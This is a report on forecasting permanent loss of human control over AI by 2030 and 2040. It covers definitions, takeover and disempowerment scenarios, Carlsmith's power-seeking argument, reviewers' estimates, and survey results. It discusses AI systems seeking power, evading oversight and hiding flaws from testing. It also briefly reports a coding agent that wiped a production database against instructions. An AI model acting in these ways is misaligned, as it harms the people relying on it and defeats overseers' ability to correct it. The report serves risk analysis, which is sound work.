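# Forecasting permanent loss of human control over AI by 2030 and 2040, and revising the forecast as evidence arrives

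## What counts as permanent loss of control, and the probability needed to forecast it

Permanent loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical event in which humanity can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that determine its future, and cannot regain the power to do so. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. In recent years AI researchers and professional forecasters have estimated the probability of this event, or of similar ones, usually by a deadline such as 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2100. Their estimates for 2030 alone range from a fraction of one percent to about one half. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they use similar names for different events, with different deadlines and assumptions. Separating these two causes takes care and a little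 arithmetic.

Loss of control would require three things, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. AI systems would need capabilities that can undermine human control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people would have to deploy them in settings that give the systems the access and opportunity to do so. In February 2026 the review found early signs of the capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities, repeated that judgement in July. The forecasts are therefore about systems that do not exist yet.

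### Which event

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates these two cases. When regaining control is extremely costly, people need plans for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering. When it is impossible, no such plan helps, and only these cases are permanent. Which case applies depends partly on what people have built beforehand. Gruetzemacher argues, for instance, that physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure, in human hands, could help move a scenario from impossible to extremely costly. A forecast of permanent loss therefore has to account for switches and institutions as well as AI.

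Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a finer scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation does limited harm and is easy to stop. One coding agent wiped a production database although it had instructions to change nothing. The ceiling for this degree is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for national-level events.
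- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. In one such scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow down badly, and people eventually pull the systems offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this degree.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all four end in human extinction.

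Permanent loss of control is close to the strict degree, but not quite the same. Stix and colleagues define their upper boundary as the point at which humanity absolutely loses control over its future, which would include a takeover that most people survive. But their graph has no place for such a takeover, because it plots severity against persistence and uses the same estimate of economic damage for both. Nothing on it can be permanent without also being about as destructive as extinction. Gruetzemacher does allow for people surviving a loss of control that is impossible to reverse, which may result in a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity.

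It also matters whose control is lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It notes that one group can have control while another has lost it, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. A company that cannot shut down one of its own AI agents has lost control locally, but this does not count as permanent loss of human control as long as somebody else can step in. Under the definition used here, a dictatorship in which a few people rule everyone else through obedient AI systems does not count either, because those few would still control the systems even though most of humanity would have lost control. Many people would think this outcome just as bad, but it needs a separate forecast.

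*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, treats such loss as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically qualifies. That is sensible for monitoring, but a forecaster needs a threshold. In this report, the threshold is whether humanity can regain control.

Most forecasting studies are about deaths instead, which are easier to measure than power. They usually forecast an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This overlaps with loss of control, but either can happen without the other, so the probability of one is not an upper or lower bound on the probability of the other. In 2023, for example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover and about half that for a takeover in which most people die.

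| Case | Permanent loss of control? | AI catastrophe? | Apollo's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database | No | No | Deviation |
| AI systems block power and ports for months, then people regain control | No | Only if over 10% die | Bounded |
| Attackers use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills 15% of people | No | Yes, if AI counts as the cause | None |
| AI systems take power for good and most people survive | Yes | No, if deaths stay under 10% | Strict in words, but unlike any of the examples |
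| AI systems kill everyone within five years | Yes | Yes | Strict |

Even "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an MIT panel used the word for more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The choice of threshold can affect a forecast more than anything else, even when the forecasters' views about AI stay the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which summarises a 2026 survey of its expert panel, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as 2%.

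### Losing control without a takeover

People can lose power without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't, and workers no longer receive most of the income. States that live on taxes from AI profits then have less reason to listen to their citizens, and companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

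In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues, who use these terms, think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

Researchers disagree on how to classify gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely too heavily on AI, and limits its main discussion to the active kind. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* counts it as loss of control. Gruetzemacher does too, classifying it as an accident after which people can still regain control, though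 with great difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could. In a forecast of permanent loss, disempowerment counts if people cannot reverse it, however it came about. It probably adds more to a forecast for 2040 than to one for 2030, since economies and states take time to reorganise, even under pressure.

### Permanence and the deadline

Suppose that on 31 December 2030 AI systems run much of the world and nobody can shut them down. Nobody could know yet whether the loss of control was permanent, because people might regain control in 2034 or any later year. Recognizing the loss can also be difficult. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem": people may be unable to say when they lost it, and may already have passed the point before any damage shows.

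This makes it hard to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The rule could require that control stay lost for ten years, but then a question about 2030 couldn't be resolved until 2040. Or a panel of judges could decide in 2031 whether recovery still looks possible, but then people would be forecasting the judges' opinion, and if control has been permanently lost, there may be no judges. Although the forecast is very hard to score, the probability still has a meaning. It is the chance that, by the deadline, humanity has entered a state it will never leave.

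Vagueness about the deadline is easier to avoid. "By 2030" can mean by the start of that year or by its end, which are about 37 and 49 months away from December 2026. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a question on a public forecasting site, stops at the end of 2029. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an estimate by Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks. He put the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" at about a coin toss, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) dropped both that condition and the words "the end of". The Forecasting Research Institute also used "by 2030" and "by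 the end of 2030" for the same number in one announcement.

### What a range means

Forecasts of rare events often come as a range, and two numbers with a dash between them can mean quite different things.

A range of probabilities sometimes reflects disagreement between people rather than each person's own uncertainty. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study with 22 participants, the sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%.

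A range can also express one person's uncertainty. Jurkovic gave a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, with a takeover by an out-of-control AI system as one possible reason. To bet on a single event, a forecaster has to use one number within the range, but the range's width still suggests how far more thought or evidence could move that number.

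Alternatively, the two ends of the range may belong to different scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the 2026 panel's median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts are conditional, so an expert can hold both without being undecided. To get one overall probability, the expert weights each forecast by the chance of its scenario. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1% under slow progress and 2% under rapid progress, with a one in four chance that progress is rapid. The overall probability is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or 0.575%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the rapid scenario. Learning that progress is rapid would raise the forecast to 2%, even without new evidence about whether the systems are safe.

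### Odds and evidence

Percentages make it hard to see how much evidence a small probability needs in order to move. Odds make it easy. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% is 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

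new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose an AI system might copy itself out of a laboratory and survive for a month. A forecaster gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028 if permanent loss of control is coming, and a 20% chance otherwise, so the ratio is 3. If it happens, the forecaster multiplies the odds of loss of control by 3. For someone who started at 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is 25%. For someone who started at 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, which is just under 3%. The same evidence therefore adds fifteen percentage points to the first forecast but only about two to the second.

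If 2028 ends without the incident, that is evidence too. The ratio is then 40% over 80%, or one half, and the person at 10% should drop to a little over 5%. That person gave the incident a 24% chance beforehand, and 24% of 25% plus 76% of 5.3% is 10%. Today's forecast should always equal the average of the forecasts one may end up with, weighted by their probabilities, so anyone who expects their forecast to be higher on average next year should raise it now.

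Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% takes about as much evidence as raising one from 10% to 50%, even though the first change is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 40. The first multiplies the odds by 10.1 (from 1/999 to 1/99), and the second multiplies them by 9 (from 1/9 to 1). Someone who goes from 0.1% to 1% after a few alarming headlines has treated those headlines as strong enough evidence to raise a 10% forecast to about 53%. Either they gave the headlines too much weight, or they had never thought carefully about the 0.1%.

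Evidence this strong is also hard to find. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 can have at most a 10% chance of occurring if loss of control is not coming, because its chance of occurring if loss of control is coming cannot exceed 100%. Better AI models are likely to be released every few months in either case, so the releases alone barely change the odds. Several weaker observations can together be about as strong if they are independent. For example, two with ratios of 3 have a combined ratio of 9. Two newspaper reports of the same incident count as one observation because they are not independent.

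### From yearly risk to 2030 and 2040

The hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It can be used to convert a forecast for one deadline into a forecast for another. If the hazard is h in every year, the cumulative probability over n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. A hazard of 1% gives 3.9% over the four years from 2027 through 2030, and 13.1% over the fourteen years from 2027 through 2040.

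The cumulative probability of permanent loss of control cannot be lower for 2040 than for 2030, because any permanent loss that has happened by 2030 will also have happened by 2040. A 2040 forecast below the same person's 2030 forecast is an error, and equal forecasts imply no added risk in the 2030s.

Forecasts for two dates can also imply a less obvious claim about how the annual risk changes. A forecast of 10% by the end of 2030 and 20% by the end of 2040 implies a hazard of about 2.6% a year up to 2030 and about 1.2% a year afterwards. The cumulative risk keeps rising, but the risk in each year falls by more than half after 2030. There may be good grounds for expecting this (perhaps the dangerous transition comes early and people either survive it or do not), but the forecaster should know that the numbers imply it.

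The wording of the deadline also matters more when the hazard is rising. With yearly hazards of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% from 2027 to 2030, the cumulative probability is about 7% by the start of 2030 and about 14% by the end of that year.

If a study gives no forecast for 2040, we can estimate one roughly by assuming a constant hazard between the dates it does cover. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from four language models, and in September 2026 their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A constant hazard between those dates would be about 0.29% a year, which implies a probability of about 3.3% by the end of 2040. The probability by 2040 is lower than this if most of the risk falls in the 2040s.

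### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the two standard ways to score a forecast once the outcome is known, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

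The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors at small probabilities, while the logarithmic score penalizes them heavily. Suppose the right figure is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected extra penalty under the Brier score is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, the same as for saying 49.1% when the right figure is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected extra penalty for the tenfold error is nearly ninety times that for the error near 50%. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one surprise can dominate a forecaster's whole record. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 after a forecast of 1%, 6.9 after a forecast of 0.1%, and infinite after a forecast of zero.

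Under any scoring rule, one decade without a loss of control does little to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 0.1% chance of permanent loss of control by 2030 and another gave 10%. If humans are still in control at the end of 2030, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99.9% and the second 90%. The likelihood ratio is 1.11, which is almost no reason to trust one over the other.

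### The figures to explain

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the expert panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3% in May and June 2026, and that the language models' median for the same event by the end of 2030 was 0.47% in September. On Metaculus, sixteen forecasters at one point gave a 7.9% probability of administrative disempowerment before 2030, with a spread of 3% to 23% among them. On 26 November 2026, Jurkovic estimated a probability of about 50% that humanity would be destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 without a substantial slowdown. The highest of these estimates is more than 150 times the lowest, but only the two lowest are about the same event.

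## Carlsmith's report: splitting the probability into steps

A single figure such as 0.3% or 50% doesn't show what the forecaster expects to go wrong. One remedy is to list the claims that would all have to be true for a catastrophe to happen, give each a probability, and multiply. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI systems at about 5%. He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims in the list were true, so their product is the probability that all the claims are true, whether or not they are independent.

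### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (science, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith said that planning and understanding matter because power helps with almost any objective, so a system that can see this has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that aim. Unlike a crashed plane, such a system would work against the people trying to stop it.

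1. **By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost: 65%.** Carlsmith based this on his own view of AI progress and on Open Philanthropy's research, and invited readers to substitute their own number.
2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** Systems that plan and understand the world would be useful for many jobs. The remaining 20% is mainly for a future in which collections of specialised systems do those jobs instead.
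3. **Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.** A safe version is one that never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. Developers select systems for measurable behaviour and do not directly control their objectives. On the other hand, Carlsmith expected testing to expose many problems, and was unsure how often systems would hide them.
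4. **Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage: 65%.** If the first three premises hold, careless organisations will probably use unsafe systems and put pressure on the others to follow. His main doubt was that smaller accidents would come first and people would react to them.
5. **This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.** A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from a takeover. But a world that had let things get so far might not recover.
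6. **The loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%.** Carlsmith means that it drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could still have.

Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives 5.1%. The first five already amount to permanent loss of control, so their product, 5.4%, is the figure to compare with other forecasts of that event. Including the sixth premise barely changes Carlsmith's estimate, but it halves that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report. He gave that premise only 50% because the values of AI systems in control might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

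Carlsmith called his number unstable. Optimistic values at every step gave a total of about 1%, pessimistic values gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. Going from 5% to 10% takes only modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. But he gave no new probabilities for the steps in the note, so readers cannot tell whether he had come to expect powerful AI sooner or had lost confidence in people's ability to control it.

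Carlsmith gave no figures for 2030 or 2040. A reader who is now certain of the first premise can drop the 65% he assigned to it, and premises two to five then give 8.3%. That figure still allows until 2070 for those premises to come true. An earlier deadline leaves less time for a takeover, but if the systems arrive early, there is also less time to learn how to make them safe, so the probability for 2030 could be higher than 8.3%.

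### How other forecasters answered

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of these reviews, published with the reviewers' permission. Their overall probabilities for 2070 range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The median is a little under 3% and the mean about 17%. The table compares Carlsmith with Thorstad, the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer, and two forecasters of AI progress, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

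| | 1. Can be built | 2. Incentives | 3. Safety much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 5. Permanent loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
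| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's, although their estimates differ by at most a factor of two on each step. They agree exactly about when the systems will be possible. Where their estimates differ, Lifland's is always higher, and multiplying the steps together compounds these small differences.

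Wallace and the engineer have the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build the systems by 2070. The engineer thought they probably would, but that warnings and corrections would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Suppose both now become convinced that the systems have arrived, and change nothing else. Wallace's 2% rises to 17%, and the engineer's to 2.5%. Someone who had only the two totals would have expected the same news to move both forecasters equally. (Wallace might well change something else too, since he suspected that people could not build such systems without coming to understand their goals.)

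Rohin Shah worked through the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported a probability of 3% in the Alignment Newsletter, then corrected it to about 4%.

A group of forecasters with strong track records answered similar questions in September 2022. Most of them had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report and had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before the dangerous systems did. The eleven individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest, then combined the other nine by multiplying their odds together and taking the ninth root (the geometric mean). The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, gave a combined 14%.

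Samotsvety also gave a 32% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within twenty years, and a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 12% chance that AGI arrives by 2042 and a catastrophe follows at some point. This is only a rough guide to loss of control by 2040, because the catastrophe could come decades after AGI, and the 38% includes catastrophes that people cause with AI they control.

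### Whether multiplying makes the total too low

In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". None of Carlsmith's six numbers looks overconfident on its own, but a forecaster who multiplies such numbers can end up with a very confident forecast without ever having felt that confident.

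Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give the wrong answer if the steps are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would give each step 50% and multiply to get 12.5%, but the right answer is 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance, and if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities like these, but it is difficult to imagine being in a world where three bad things have already happened, and he accepted that people may not adjust enough.

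The number of steps also affects the result. Someone unwilling to go above 90% on any step cannot get a total above 53% with six steps, or 35% with ten. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he said he had grown used to thinking in six. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, which suggests that the effect can be large. When Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions), the survey asked them whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the probability they would otherwise have given.

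Lifland and Soares objected that Carlsmith's list treats humanity as safe if any one of its steps fails to happen. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity survives only 33% of the time. In that case, the same reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes the estimated risk too high. Carlsmith reworded his premises positively but kept the structure, so the rewording could not test this objection.

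A list of steps can also leave out routes to the same outcome. People might release an unsafe system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without strong incentives, and a system without all three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith said his total was therefore a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two.

These are good reasons to check the product of the steps against a direct estimate, but weaker reasons to give up the steps. A direct estimate can err in the other direction because, as Carlsmith notes, it can hide how many things have to happen. Without the probabilities for each step, other forecasters would have little to argue about in Kokotajlo's 65% and the engineer's 2%.

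### A range for each step

Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability, but nobody knows that the third is 40% likely rather than 30% or 60%. Suppose a forecaster considers two equally likely values for each of the first five premises, with each pair averaging to Carlsmith's figure: 40% or 90% for the first, 65% or 95% for the second, 10% or 70% for the third, 40% or 90% for the fourth, and 10% or 70% for the fifth. If the values are independent, there are 32 equally likely combinations, and the chance of permanent loss of control by 2070 ranges from 0.1% to 38% across them.

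The mean of the 32 results is 5.4%, the same as the result from Carlsmith's single numbers, but the median is only 2%. Multiplying the probabilities spreads the high results much further from the middle than the low ones, which cannot go below zero. Only seven combinations are above the mean. All seven use the high value for both the third and fifth premises, and together they make up nearly three-quarters of the sum of the 32 results.

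For a decision, the forecaster needs the mean. If a thousand civilisations each had values drawn in this way, about 54 would lose control, not 20, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save about 27. The 2% is the median, meaning that a forecaster who learned the true value of each step would be as likely to end up with a total above 2% as below it. The median can help in deciding what to study first. In this example, learning that the third and fifth premises both have their high values would raise the forecast to 17%, and learning that both have their low values would cut it to 0.3%.

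The mean stays at 5.4% only because the values are independent. If they are all high or all low together, the result is 38% half the time and 0.1% the other half, which raises the mean to 19% even though the range for each step is unchanged. A forecaster who puts a range on each step therefore also has to say how the values vary together, which can matter more than the width of the ranges.

### "Dissolving AI risk"

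Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, was the most ambitious attempt to use ranges. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums about steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The aim was to estimate the probability that out-of-control AGI ever causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the method in 2018 to argue that we should not be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

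The survey answers implied a risk of 18.7% when Bates treated them as single numbers, but the simulation gave 1.6%. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that much more money should go to finding out whether we do.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, though, and the simple mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%. Critics in the discussion of the essay argued that bets should be based on the simple mean, and they were right, for the reason shown by the example of the thousand civilisations. If an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the event happens 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who accepted bets at that price would lose money. The geometric mean is better justified as a way to combine several people's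 forecasts of the same event, which is how Samotsvety used it. Bates defended it on those grounds, but also said that no single summary could replace the whole distribution.

Another objection was to the random mixing of respondents' answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step from one or the other at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because almost every simulated forecaster gets the optimist's 10% on at least one step. Real respondents were less extreme, and Bates found only modest correlations between their answers. Still, when Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%. Most of the reduction in the estimate therefore came from the choice of average and from mixing respondents' answers.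 The distribution is still lopsided, so the advice to find out which steps have low values still holds.

### Risk models without a track record

Engineers have multiplied probabilities along chains of events since at least 1975, when a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of reactor accidents. They use event trees, which start from a failure and branch forward into its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back through every combination of causes. Carlsmith's argument is one branch of an event tree, and a fault tree would also have to include the routes to disaster that he left out.

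Several groups are now adapting these methods to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose scenarios and divide each into measurable parts: how many people attempt an attack, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They first estimate each part for attackers with little or no help from AI. Experts then use an AI's results on particular tests to judge how much it changes each part, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of the total damage. The method could be used to estimate the probability that cyberattacks cause more than a given amount of damage in a year.

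This method is much closer to ordinary engineering than Carlsmith's subjective numbers, and it suits cyberattacks because people attacked computers long before AI could help them. Murray and colleagues intend the method for loss of control as well, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. The risk of losing control to AI is zero by definition without AI, so experts have no baseline to adjust. The record with AI provides little more help. Even if the AI systems of the past four years had all been capable of taking control permanently, four years without a takeover would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a 50% chance of takeover each year. If they were not capable of it, the absence of a takeover is almost no evidence about systems that are.

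Correlated steps are a problem here too. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. They recommend tools including copulas, which are formulas for making uncertain quantities rise and fall together, and Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which, plus a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A network for Carlsmith's argument could include a variable for how hard AI is to control, with arrows to the third, fourth and fifth premises. Evidence that control is hard would then automatically raise the probabilities of all three.

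*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare scenario models with Bayesian networks. Bayesian networks handle dependence and new evidence well, but they become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Six yes-or-no variables that can all depend on one another need 63 probabilities, where Carlsmith needed six. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail. Engineers can do this far better for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system working in an open environment.

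More data will help with some steps sooner than others. Tests can measure whether AI systems plan, deceive or find ways around restrictions, and accidents will show how quickly people respond. Forecasters can also make the whole estimate depend on the speed of AI progress, as the 2026 expert panel did. But there are no cases of Carlsmith's fifth step, from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of power, and the table's estimates for it range from 0.5% to 95%.

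## The survey of AI researchers and the MIT expert panel

Open Philanthropy chose the few dozen people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. A far larger group answered a direct question about extinction in October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people at 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied.

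Strong self-selection by worried researchers looks unlikely, despite the low response rate. The invitation reduced this risk by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Industry researchers were underrepresented, but their median answer on extinction was the same as that of academics.

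### Four wordings

Everyone was asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each person then saw one of three more specific questions. The basic version was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the means in a preprint of the same paper.

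| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

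The wording about inability to control AI comes closest to permanent loss of control. It also produced the highest answers, even though a disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also one caused by AI advances, and so cannot be more probable than the broader event. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute comfortably to chance. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

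Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed the extinction question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a separate survey let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, they mostly named more immediate and social concerns than extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can worry mainly about disinformation and still answer 5% when asked about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, more than for any other scenario listed. The criticism does show that the 5% figure came from asking respondents for a number that many may never have considered before.

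### What a missing date does

A forecast with no deadline covers the whole future, so it should be higher than a forecast for the next century. Yet adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points and left the median at 5%. Taken literally, the answers imply that nearly nine-tenths of the risk falls in the next hundred years. Respondents may have believed that, or they may have had no particular period in mind.

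Neither version gives a probability for 2030 or 2040, so a reader who wants one has to assume when the risk arrives. If the risk is 5% over a hundred years, with the same hazard each year, it comes to about 0.4% by the end of 2030 and 0.9% by the end of 2040. Alternatively, the risk might arrive all at once, when machines first outperform people at every task. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance of that by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between the two gives 16% by 2030 and 36% by 2040. Multiplying these by the median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome gives 0.8% and 1.8%. Using the 19.4% mean from the question about control instead, and assuming such machines arrive eventually, gives 3.1% and 7%.

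The estimate for 2030 can thus vary about eightfold even when the researchers' answers stay the same. Their timing forecasts also go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues tested one kind of framing directly by randomly assigning respondents to two question formats. Half got the fixed-years format, in which they estimated how likely a milestone was by given dates. The other half got the fixed-probabilities format, in which they estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Because assignment was random, the two groups should on average hold the same beliefs.

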